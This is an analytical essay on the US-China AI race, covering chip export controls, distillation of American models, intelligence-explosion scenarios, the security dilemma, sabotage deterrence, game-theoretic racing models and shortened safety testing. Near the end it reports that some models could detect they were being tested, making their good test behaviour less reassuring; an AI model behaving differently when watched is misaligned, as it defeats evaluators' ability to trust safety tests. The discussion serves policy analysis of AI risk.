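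### What export controls have done

Chinese companies have much less compute than American ones, although the ratio depends on what one counts. The US makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Chinese companies also use American chips, so the ratio of compute in use is smaller. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, has used a ratio of five.

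China's own chip production suffers from two shortages. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments block their sale to China. Chinese factories also can't make enough of the very fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours reported that Huawei had used Chinese-made memory in about 16 per cent of its 2026 AI chips and relied on stockpiles, smuggling and slower substitutes for the rest. It expected American chips to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027.

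Some of those chips arrive legally. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 in January 2026, but Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off on buying them to protect the country's chipmakers. The companies instead bought more than a million graphics cards made for gaming and design work, which fall just under the export limits. Smugglers bring in other chips, in one case after replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

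Renting chips is the largest channel. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with their training data on hard drives in their suitcases. They had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips there, and planned to train a model on them and fly home with it.

Chris McGuire, who worked on the original controls in the Biden White House, acknowledged in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* that the controls let Chinese companies legally train on American cloud services. But he thought they would hurt more as AI advanced. He said DeepSeek's breakthrough model probably cost around $500 million, far more than the company's published figure, though a state could still afford that. Staying six months behind becomes steadily more expensive as leading models need more chips.

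McGuire is right about the cost, but higher costs alone don't lengthen the lag. In the calculation above, the lag stays the same if the compute ratio does, however much both sides spend, so the controls widen the lead only if they increase the ratio. Schneider expects the ratio to stay between 10 and 13 to one for the next five years, and AI Futures Project found the gap on track to remain the same size. The project estimated that controls made compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, which also spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025.

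Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories are short of compute because of limited capital as well as export controls. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Beijing could provide more capital through subsidies, but the companies still couldn't buy chips that export controls block.

Tighter enforcement could change the ratio. Malaysia began requiring export permits after Washington threatened to restrict shipments there, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Tom's Hardware reported that by November 2026 the US had also tightened its rules on renting, and that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had allegedly delayed releases for lack of chips. If the US closed every channel and China had only its own production, the fiftyfold ratio would imply a lag of about 17 months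 with shared methods and 29 without. McGuire thinks that a lead of 18 to 24 months would be too long for China to offset by putting AI to use faster. Better enforcement might produce a lead that long, but only if it were nearly complete.

Chip export controls may affect how much AI China can use more than how good its best model is. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that they affect a whole industry more easily than a single training run. A company can gather enough chips to train one excellent model and still lack the chips to run it for millions of customers. This also limits the advantage that Brundage and Werner see in China's power supply, because a 10-gigawatt data centre still needs chips.

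Graylin objects that denying chips to China speeds up the development of Chinese chips, which he puts one or two generations behind the best Western designs. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production and accepts that its models will lag in the meantime. Brundage and Werner may well be right that controls only postpone the inevitable, but a ten-year delay could cover the whole period in which Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo expect superintelligence, so it matters a great deal to anyone who shares their timelines.

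### How much China gains by copying

If the Americans have 16 times the compute, Chinese models should be further behind than they are. IFP estimated that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, close to the 12 in the table above. It also estimated that Chinese companies make up about half of that lead (6.5 months) through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, notes that developers use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. American companies object when rivals collect answers from their models without permission.

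Distillation works because a model trained on a stronger model's answers can learn skills that the stronger model's developer paid heavily to create. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese firms of generating over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September the company was accusing five firms of taking more than 180 million messages in five months. These counts come from a company that wants protection from cheaper competitors, and they don't show how much the Chinese models improved. Graylin thinks critics exaggerate the copying, since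 about half the world's AI researchers come from China.

American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and try to block the harvesting. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the harvested data by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk points out that even when the reasoning is hidden, a programmer using Claude still sees the code it writes and the actions it takes. A Chinese company can train on those and check the results by running the code. Chinese companies also save money by waiting, because they can buy training data that American companies paid a premium for, or adopt methods that Americans have shown to work.

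ChinaTalk estimates that if all of this help disappeared, China would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven. That would be a real gain for American security policy, but the lead would still be less than two years.

China's dependence on American progress also affects how much of its lead the US would lose by pausing. With a seven-month lead, the US would be one month ahead after the six-month safety pause that Aschenbrenner has in mind, if China carried on at full speed. ChinaTalk argues that China would probably slow down too, because it would have fewer new American models to learn from. That is most plausible if American companies keep building models but delay releasing them. If they stop building, they also lose part of their real lead. Racing helps Chinese companies too, because they can learn more from each stronger model that an American company releases.

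### If AI takes over AI research

All of these estimates assume that progress continues at about its present speed. The best reason to think a lead of months could be enough is the possibility of an intelligence explosion, which Brundage and Werner do not discuss. At Aschenbrenner's normal rate of algorithmic progress, half an order of magnitude a year, a seven-month lead would make the leader's algorithms about twice as efficient. If automated researchers fit ten years of that progress into one, the same lead would make them more than 800 times as efficient.

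The lead could also lengthen once companies began automating AI research. Automated researchers run on chips, so a country with 16 times the compute could run roughly 16 times as many of them, or give each one far more experiments. An American company could keep its best system internal and use it only for research, so Chinese companies could not distil it. Tighter export controls would then limit how many automated researchers China could run, as well as slowing the training of its models. Schneider's compute ratio has only a modest effect on the lag today, but it could become the most important factor in the contest.

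An American lead in automating AI research might not last. If Chinese spies stole the American model's weights, China would have the same automated researchers, though fewer chips to run them on. China might also develop its own. AI research is mostly software work, and ChinaTalk judges that Chinese companies have copied most, and come closest to the American frontier, in coding by AI agents. China's own intelligence explosion might therefore start only months after America's. If the easy discoveries ran out after a year or so, China would later reach much the same level. It would fall further and further behind only if the gains kept coming.

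The evidence from 2026 shows fast and fairly steady progress. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index had risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning had gained only six points a year, so progress sped up then, but an intelligence explosion should make it speed up again. If automation were already giving American companies a compounding advantage, the gap with China should also have widened, but on AISI's tests it was narrower in mid-2026 than in 2025. The nine-month estimate reported in November is based on restrictions on chips and copying, not on faster American research.

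Hacking is a possible exception. AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and cautioned that the lag it had measured could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make the same jumps. Public scores also don't show what the companies are doing with unreleased systems. AI may therefore be doing a growing share of the research without having produced a runaway lead. A steady trend up to 2026 can't rule out such a lead in 2027.

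The US would have its best chance of a decisive lead if the intelligence explosion came within the next five years, while it still had more than ten times China's compute. It would also have to stop the theft and copying that have kept China within months of it. Even then, China's AI might be only about six months behind when the explosion began.

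## Whether racing provokes China to race

How long an American lead lasts depends partly on how hard China tries to close it. Several critics think that American racing makes China try harder and more recklessly. They are applying an idea from international relations called the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind. The first state takes that response as proof of hostile intent and goes further, so two governments that only want to be safe can end up in an arms race.

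The political scientist Robert Jervis gave a classic account of the security dilemma in 1978. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) considers how competition over AGI might affect relations between states. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers in it. In her chapter, Sarah Kreps traces Jervis's dilemma to uncertainty. A government that can't tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones assumes the worst, and if it also expects the rival to grow stronger, it may decide that striking now is safer than waiting. Her example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the US and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

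AI is especially hard to judge from outside. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't measure progress in AI, which consists of data, code and work on privately owned computers. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add in the same collection that civilian and military AI often look identical. With small changes, drones that monitor crops could scout a battlefield. A Chinese official looking at a new American data centre can't tell whether it will be used to run chatbots, plan attacks or both.

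Some of what Aschenbrenner wants would not be very provocative. Karl Mueller, who wrote the chapter on preventing attacks, points out that most measures to protect AI facilities add little to a state's ability to attack. The US could therefore guard its laboratories much better without greatly alarming China. But Aschenbrenner also argues publicly that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, a claim that is much harder for Beijing to ignore.

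### From American racing to Chinese recklessness

Brundage and Werner apply this reasoning to the Communist Party's fear of losing power. Their argument has four premises:

1. Chinese leaders judge American AI partly by how Washington describes and pursues it.
2. If Washington seems to want AI for military supremacy, or to stir up dissent inside China, they will see it as a threat to party rule.
3. A party that feared for its rule would take extreme measures. It might cut corners on safety, consolidate the industry around one national champion, attack chokepoints in the chip supply, bring forward an invasion of Taiwan, or even declare war.
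4. Reassurance would reduce the fear and give Chinese leaders room to be careful.

There is good evidence for the first premise. Beijing plainly follows what Americans say about AI and resents some of it. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in AI development and continued limits on chip sales to China. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026) reports that, within two days, a Foreign Ministry spokesman had condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and the state-run Global Times had called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

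The second premise is still a conjecture. Brundage and Werner wrote in April 2025 that China did not yet seem to regard AI as a matter of the party's survival. The Foreign Ministry's complaint was about one company's chief executive and doesn't show that this has changed.

Some milder forms of the response described in the third premise have already happened. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner 2024), an earlier version of the argument, described how China responded to American export controls and tariffs by limiting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, and by announcing a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry in May 2024. American talk about an AGI race may have had little to do with these measures. The fund was also the third of its kind in a decade, so China had begun pursuing its own chip industry before the Biden administration restricted its access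 to American chips.

The extreme measures remain conjectures. In 2026 China still had several competing AI developers, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, and no single champion. Werner warned that if Beijing took the threat of Western AI domination seriously, it might try to seize Taiwan "at any moment". But Beijing claimed Taiwan long before anyone was racing to build AGI, and a war there would cut off chips that Chinese companies use. The danger is still real, because America would probably lose more, since it has more AI companies that depend on Taiwanese factories. If China did invade, though, it would be hard to say how much AI had contributed to the decision.

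China hasn't abandoned caution under pressure either. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, says it has introduced the world's most extensive AI regulations over four years without dramatically slowing innovation. But the early rules mainly protected the state's control of information, and safeguards for AI agents, which act on their own, are only now emerging. This record is therefore better evidence of Beijing's willingness to regulate than of how it would treat a dangerous model that might let China overtake the United States.

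The US has not tested the fourth premise, because no administration has kept up a policy of reassuring Beijing about AI. American leaders have mostly done the opposite. In September 2026 President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

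### What scholars of security disagree about

In his own chapter for RAND and Perry World House, Brundage argues more broadly that ordinary competition is dangerous even if Chinese leaders don't fear for their rule. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He argues that companies already cut corners to keep up with one another, and that governments under similar pressure would hand more military decisions to machines.

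He describes two kinds of war that could follow. In a "flash war", automated systems on each side react to the other faster than people can intervene, as trading programs did in the stock-market crash of May 2010. In a pre-emptive war, a government attacks because it believes its rival will soon have AI that can neutralise its nuclear deterrent. The superpowers took years to learn how to live with nuclear weapons, through diplomacy and military contacts, but Brundage worries that AI could shift the balance in weeks or months.

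Kreps thinks faster AGI development might make the world safer. In her view, the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows what anyone else can do. She expects that period to last 15 to 30 years if nothing shortens it. Faster development would end the uncertainty sooner, and AGI could then help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or a military exercise.

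Kreps assumes that governments can see roughly how far their rivals have got from published tests and the size of training runs. But racing gives them reasons to hide their progress. She acknowledges that a country that is open while its rival is secretive could lose out, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. American companies already hold back models and hide their reasoning. If competition increases secrecy, going faster could shorten the uncertain period but also make it more dangerous.

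Much like Winter-Levy and Lalwani, James Fearon concludes in his chapter that AGI is unlikely to overcome a nuclear-armed state's ability to retaliate. On this view, China could develop AGI after the United States and still keep its independence, so neither country needs to race whatever the risks.

Fearon also gives one of the better historical examples of a security dilemma. The US wanted missile defences to protect its cities, and it withdrew from the treaty that limited them. Russia then developed new weapons designed to get around those defences and threaten the cities anyway, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. The American defences appear to have contributed to Russia's decision.

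Nuclear weapons protect China from invasion much better than they protect the party from its own citizens. Fearon's reassurance is therefore incomplete, because Brundage and Werner fear that China will react to American subversion as well as to American military power. Fearon expects AI to make propaganda more effective, but he thinks it far-fetched that anyone could use it to persuade a whole population of one view. The party has spent decades controlling information and might worry more about AI propaganda than he does.

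Mueller is more interested in what leaders believe than in what AGI can do. Chinese leaders who expect American AGI to make them helpless may attack even if Fearon is right. He gives the example of Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. He advises the country leading in AI not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. But he doubts that the US government could follow this advice, since AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims to investors.

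He also doubts that restraint would achieve much. Foreign governments tend to notice whatever fits their suspicions, and when a rival's actions and words conflict, they believe the actions. "Racing hard" may make reassurance harder, he writes, but holding back wouldn't necessarily change Beijing's mind. This is a serious problem for Brundage and Werner, who want the US to reassure China while competing vigorously and keeping its lead.

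### Sabotage instead of a faster race

China could also respond by slowing the Americans down. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made this the central idea of "Superintelligence Strategy", which he published in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state seeking exclusive control of superintelligence threatens its rivals, because it can dominate them if it succeeds and everyone may suffer if it loses control of the system. They conclude that rivals will sabotage the project before it finishes.

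They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A threatened state could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then physically attack data centres if those failed. If both sides expect this, neither should try for a monopoly.

This argument depends much less on American rhetoric than Brundage and Werner's does. Even a friendly and tactful US would frighten China if it were about to gain exclusive control of superintelligence. To reassure China, the US would have to give up the monopoly or leave China able to prevent it. Mueller cites Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang for the idea of reassuring China by deliberately leaving American AI facilities open to attack. That conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan to secure the labs.

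Sabotage works as a deterrent only if China notices an American bid for monopoly in time and can do enough damage to stop it. Mueller thinks the American AI industry is too large and varied to attack easily. An attack small enough to deny might achieve little, and a large one could start a war. He also suggests that Chinese leaders may be content to let the US reach AGI first, then copy the results and put them to better use. Sabotage would also deprive Chinese companies of the American models they learn from. They would have much less to lose once American companies stopped releasing their best systems, which is also when an attempt at monopoly would look most likely.

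### Whether China is already racing for AGI

The idea that the US might provoke China to race assumes that China isn't already racing. In 2017 China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of losing an AI race date from that year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But a country can lead in AI by using it in factories, hospitals and government offices, without trying to be the first to build a machine that can do almost any intellectual job.

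Chinese policymakers seem to care more about this wider use. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, describes them as focused on secure supply chains and on spreading AI through the economy. They appear to believe that a takeoff, or intelligence explosion, is still far off. He says Chinese companies share that view, partly because they have less computing power. But they are also working on AI that improves AI and trying to catch up with the Americans.

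Some of the people running those companies are openly aiming for AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has told the Chinese press in interviews that AGI is his company's goal. Eddie Wu, a co-founder of Alibaba and now its chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main objective in AI. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, recalls that several experts long insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning that it had not adopted Silicon Valley's belief in AGI. That description always fit the government better than it fit founders like Liang.

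A Chinese founder can pursue AGI without the state running a crash programme to build it. OpenAI and Anthropic were pursuing AGI long before American politicians took much interest in it. But if a Chinese company came close, the state could quickly take over its work, so the US should watch the companies as well as official plans.

Xi Jinping has shown increasing concern about the dangers of AI. In June 2026 he warned of a "loss of control", CBS News reported, and a month later he said countries must work together to keep AI under human control. In September China published the third version of its framework for managing AI risks. According to enikos.gr's *Κίνα*, a Greek summary of a Guardian report, the framework covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks using powerful models, and self-improving AI, which is still hypothetical. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told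 the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common on these risks than people might assume.

These statements suggest that Chinese leaders understand why a reckless race would be dangerous, but they don't show that China would slow down. American leaders of AI companies have given similar warnings for years while building more powerful systems, and Xi may also want to look responsible to other countries.

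Beijing has rejected calls to slow down. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Guardian that China regards AI as essential to national sovereignty and sees these calls as an attempt to lock in America's advantage, enikos.gr reported. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts in the Global Times who saw no real difference between Americans who wanted a slowdown and those who opposed one, and who thought both groups wanted to contain China.

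Amodei's proposal was a poor test of whether China would accept mutual restraint, because it came with a demand to keep restricting China's access to chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked in the Los Angeles Times what cooperation would look like if Washington wanted Beijing's help with safety while limiting its access to advanced computing power. China's refusal shows that it won't accept a slowdown that keeps it in second place, but it might still accept equal limits.

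Opinion below the top level of government also appears less settled. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) found scepticism in Chinese technology and policy circles but not outright rejection, much like the reaction in the US. This leaves more room for agreement than the Foreign Ministry's reply suggests, because sceptics can change their minds if the terms or the evidence improve.

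### The case for racing anyway

Supporters of racing can reply that China's ambitions don't depend on American rhetoric. The 2017 plan came seven years before Aschenbrenner's essays, and a government that considers AI a matter of sovereignty would pursue it whatever American politicians said. Thompson says he often hears a version of this reasoning, in which America should slow down before it builds something that escapes human control but can't unless China does too, and China won't.

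They can also argue that China would exploit American restraint. If the US slowed down, Chinese companies could use the time to catch up while Beijing kept calling for cooperation. Even Brundage notes in his chapter that the Soviet Union blatantly violated the treaty banning biological weapons. Anyone who wants the US to give up some of its lead in return for goodwill has to take that precedent seriously.

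The reply is a strong argument against a unilateral slowdown but a weaker one against Brundage and Werner, who want the US to keep competing while making clear that it isn't trying to overthrow the Chinese Communist Party. China could have its own ambitions and still work faster, or take more risks, when it felt threatened. China's goal of leading in AI by 2030 also doesn't explain why it would attack Taiwan or abandon safety testing.

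In a simple model, Chinese effort equals a fixed amount, which represents China's own ambition, plus a fraction of American effort, which represents provocation. To use invented numbers, if American effort is 100, Chinese effort might be 20 plus half of that, or 70. If the US cuts its effort to 80, China's falls to 60. Both countries are racing less, but the gap between them has shrunk from 30 to 20. If Chinese effort did not respond at all, it would stay at 70 and the gap would shrink to 10.

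American racing can therefore provoke China and still increase the American lead. If the US slows down unilaterally, its lead shrinks unless China cuts back at least as much. A hawk could accept everything Brundage and Werner say about provocation and still choose to race, because hawks care most about the gap between the two countries. The critics care more about the total amount of racing, since they think a hurried Chinese system could harm Americans even if it is inferior to American ones. Evidence about how strongly China responds would help both sides, but it wouldn't settle whether the gap or the total matters more.

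### Telling a provoked race from an independent one

If the US is provoking China, Chinese spending on advanced AI should jump after a specific American move, such as the launch of a government AGI project, and ease when the US becomes less threatening. If China is racing independently, its spending should follow its own plans and technical progress whatever the US does. Public statements are weak evidence because Chinese officials have an incentive to blame their choices on the US. Internal documents explaining why officials approved a large training cluster would be much stronger evidence.

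When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, Beijing held its companies back from buying them. A government that wanted AGI as fast as possible would probably have let them buy the chips, so the decision also suggests that Beijing was willing to give up some speed in AI for independence in chips. American policy has probably strengthened that preference. Lee told the Los Angeles Times that each country wants to prevent the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. There is fairly good evidence, then, that the US has provoked a race in chipmaking, but much less that it has provoked a government race to AGI.

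Safety rules could provide another test. If Chinese regulators began exempting the strongest models from registration and testing soon after an American breakthrough, that would support the claim that pressure leads China to cut corners on safety. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that since 2017 Beijing has shifted between promoting AI and controlling it, depending on its economic position and how capable it thinks China is relative to others. This partly supports Brundage and Werner, because it means China's sense of falling behind can affect its policy. But a real American lead could create that sense even if Washington constantly reassured Beijing.

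The loud American race talk of 2024 to 2026 did not produce the extreme Chinese reactions that Brundage and Werner feared. China may be harder to provoke than they thought. Another possibility, which Chan's account suggests, is that Chinese policymakers weren't very frightened because they thought a takeoff was distant. In that case, the past two years are little guide to how they would behave if they changed their minds. A striking American breakthrough could persuade them that takeoff was near, and they would then have to decide what to do while the US was already ahead.

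## How racing raises accident and misuse risk

Even if American racing had no effect on China, it could still make American AI more dangerous. A company in a hurry has less time to test a model, so it may miss a dangerous ability. It may release the model or use it internally before the safeguards are reliable. It may also let dangerous abilities spread, because protecting a model from thieves slows research and selling it widely brings in money. Poor testing and weak safeguards can lead to accidents or misuse, while theft and careless release mainly lead to misuse.

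Aschenbrenner accepts that haste is dangerous, which is why he wants a healthy lead. To answer him, the critics have to show that the danger added by racing outweighs the benefit of a better chance of reaching AGI first.

### A model of skimping on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

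A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, as opposed to losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also has a cost. With n teams, this one already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now faces an extra risk of ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at

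s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ set at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race has a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster. Halving the enmity removes the danger altogether. Five teams at full enmity would have an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

If every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's safety level, s, depends on the size of its lead, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to be less safe than the leader by Δ. It would then get s − Δ from winning, compared with s(1 − e) from letting the leader win, where e is the share of the payoff it loses when the leader wins instead. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the safest the leader can be without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

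Doubling the lead therefore doubles the leader's safety, up to the maximum, and so does halving the enmity. The first result supports Aschenbrenner and the second supports his critics. All the teams in the model share one level of enmity, but the runner-up's enmity is what limits the leader in this calculation. If the US is ahead, how careful it can be depends on how much China minds losing. An American government that seemed to threaten the Communist Party's rule would then make its own laboratories less safe.

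In the model, precautions always slow a team down and the race has one winner. Some real safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, so real companies have more reason to be careful than the model's teams do. The teams also cannot make a deal on safety levels.

### When rivals hold back

Brundage worked on the possibility of a deal years before he wrote about China. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines when AI companies would cooperate on safety. All three were at OpenAI at the time. The paper defines cooperation as each company maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety while still competing on everything else.

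They considered two companies, each of which can be careful or careless. For either company, let a be the payoff if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is careless, and d if both are careless. If it thinks the other will be careful with probability p, it does better to be careful when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

A company is therefore more likely to be careful if it trusts its rival more, gains more from mutual care, loses less by being careful alone, gains less by exploiting a careful rival, or expects to suffer more if both are careless. As an invented example, suppose its payoff is 10 if both companies are careful (a), 0 if only it is careful (b), 8 if only its rival is careful (c) and 4 if both are careless (d). The company then needs to be at least 67 per cent sure that its rival will be careful. If it learns that a careless race is more dangerous than it thought,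 so that d falls to 1, it needs to be only 33 per cent sure. Fear of a shared disaster can therefore partly make up for a lack of trust. But if c were 12, the companies would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would make being careful the better choice for either of them.

Askell and colleagues thought that close front-runners would find it harder to cooperate, because each has more to gain from not cooperating. They also argued that drug companies, which profit from speed too, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, lawsuits and customers punish unsafe products much more in established industries. AI companies faced few such rules in 2019, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns. The US and China are in an even worse position, since no regulator has authority over them.

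In later models, too, rivals hold back only when they think the danger is high. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. A firm that gets ahead of that knowledge exposes both to disaster. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, the leader can do better by pausing until safety catches up, and at intermediate levels either pattern can last. The risk may have to be very high before both rivals choose safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which an unsafe player can lose everything. If both players must commit to being always safe or always unsafe, both end up unsafe whenever the chance of that loss is under about 51 per cent. Mutual safety becomes the only stable result at about 92 per cent. These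 figures depend on the rewards in that game, but they show that a big enough prize can outweigh a large danger.

Models of racing differ on whether secrecy makes it more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know how capable everyone is. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms have more trouble holding back when they can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The second result probably applies better to AI, since real developers watch each other and adjust. It also suggests that American companies make restraint harder, both among themselves and with China, when they keep AI models to themselves.

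### How bad would a Chinese win be?

An example with illustrative numbers shows what a government would have to believe for racing to make sense. If the US races, the risk of a catastrophic accident is 20 per cent and the chance that the US is first is 90 per cent. If it is cautious, those figures fall to 10 and 60 per cent. A safe American win is worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and a safe Chinese win w.

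- Racing is worth 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1w), or 0.72 + 0.08w.
- Caution is worth 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4w), or 0.54 + 0.36w.

Racing is better only if 0.18 is more than 0.28w, so w must be below about 0.64. w corresponds to 1 − e in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where e is a country's enmity, so racing is better only for a country whose enmity is above about 0.36.

Someone who thinks a Chinese win would be nearly as good as an American one should choose caution, and someone who thinks it would be a disaster should race. How much danger haste adds matters as much. If caution still carries a 10 per cent risk, the highest accident risk at which racing breaks even is as follows:

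| Value of a safe Chinese win (w) | Break-even accident risk from racing |
|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as a catastrophe) | 40% |
| 0.25 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 0.75 | 17% |
| 1 (as good as an American win) | 10% |

Most of the former lab staff agree with Aschenbrenner that a Chinese win would be worse. They can put w at 0.5 and still oppose racing if they think it raises the risk to 30 per cent. Aschenbrenner might put w below zero because he fears a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. Racing would then be worth a risk of more than 40 per cent.

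Other changes to the example can weaken or strengthen the case for racing. If a cautious US still had a 75 per cent chance of being first, racing would be better only if w were below 0.31. The example also assumes that Chinese developers would be as careful as American ones. If a Chinese system carried a 20 per cent risk whatever the US did, the threshold would rise from 0.64 to 0.75, because a cautious US would be more likely to lose the race to a reckless rival.

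*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that developers will race however terrible the catastrophe. In its model, the risk is the same in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player decides whether to wait. The worked example gives the same result if racing and caution both carry a 20 per cent risk, since racing is then better whenever w is below 1. The catastrophe affects the decision only if caution makes it less likely, so a government that believes precautions don't work has no safety reason to slow down.

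Nobody has measured any of these probabilities. There is better evidence on whether competition has made companies less careful.

### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days (reproduced in Goldbach, 2025, *Need Longer AI Testing Time*). Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. For o3, which OpenAI was about to release, some testers had less than a week.

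OpenAI had also promised to test specially trained versions of its models to see whether they could, for example, help someone make a virus more transmissible. According to the article, it had done this only to a limited extent, with an older and weaker model. Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities (Lawfare, *Steven Adler*), told the paper that companies that skipped such tests might be underestimating the worst risks. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation could explain some of the change, but automated tests can't find a danger that nobody has thought to test for.

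Other companies have given outside testers little time too. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists testing times that companies and testers have disclosed. One outside group had seven days with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025 but worked on GPT-5 for three weeks that summer. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, declined to give a formal assessment of the same model because designing the experiments would have taken too long. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI companies, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such tests. An AI model compiled the list, a person only spot-checked it, and many releases are missing, so it is weak evidence of a trend, but it suggests that very short tests weren't limited to OpenAI.

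Testers were still complaining in July 2026, when Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some had only days where they once had weeks. They also had to share limited access to each model, and some models could detect that they were being tested, so their good behaviour in a test was less reassuring. Testers also have to stay on good terms with the companies, which decide whether to let outsiders in at all, so more time would help with only some of these problems.

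On 16 April 2025, a few days after the Financial Times report, Adler published an essay calling for a "minimum testing period" for the most advanced AI. He summed up his case as "When rushing wins, we all lose. Safety shouldn't put you behind." A common minimum would change the incentives that Askell and colleagues described. If every company had to wait the same minimum time before release, none could gain a few weeks on its rivals by testing less. Two weeks later Adler warned against relying on a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to be the safest. He wanted minimum safety practices for all of them.

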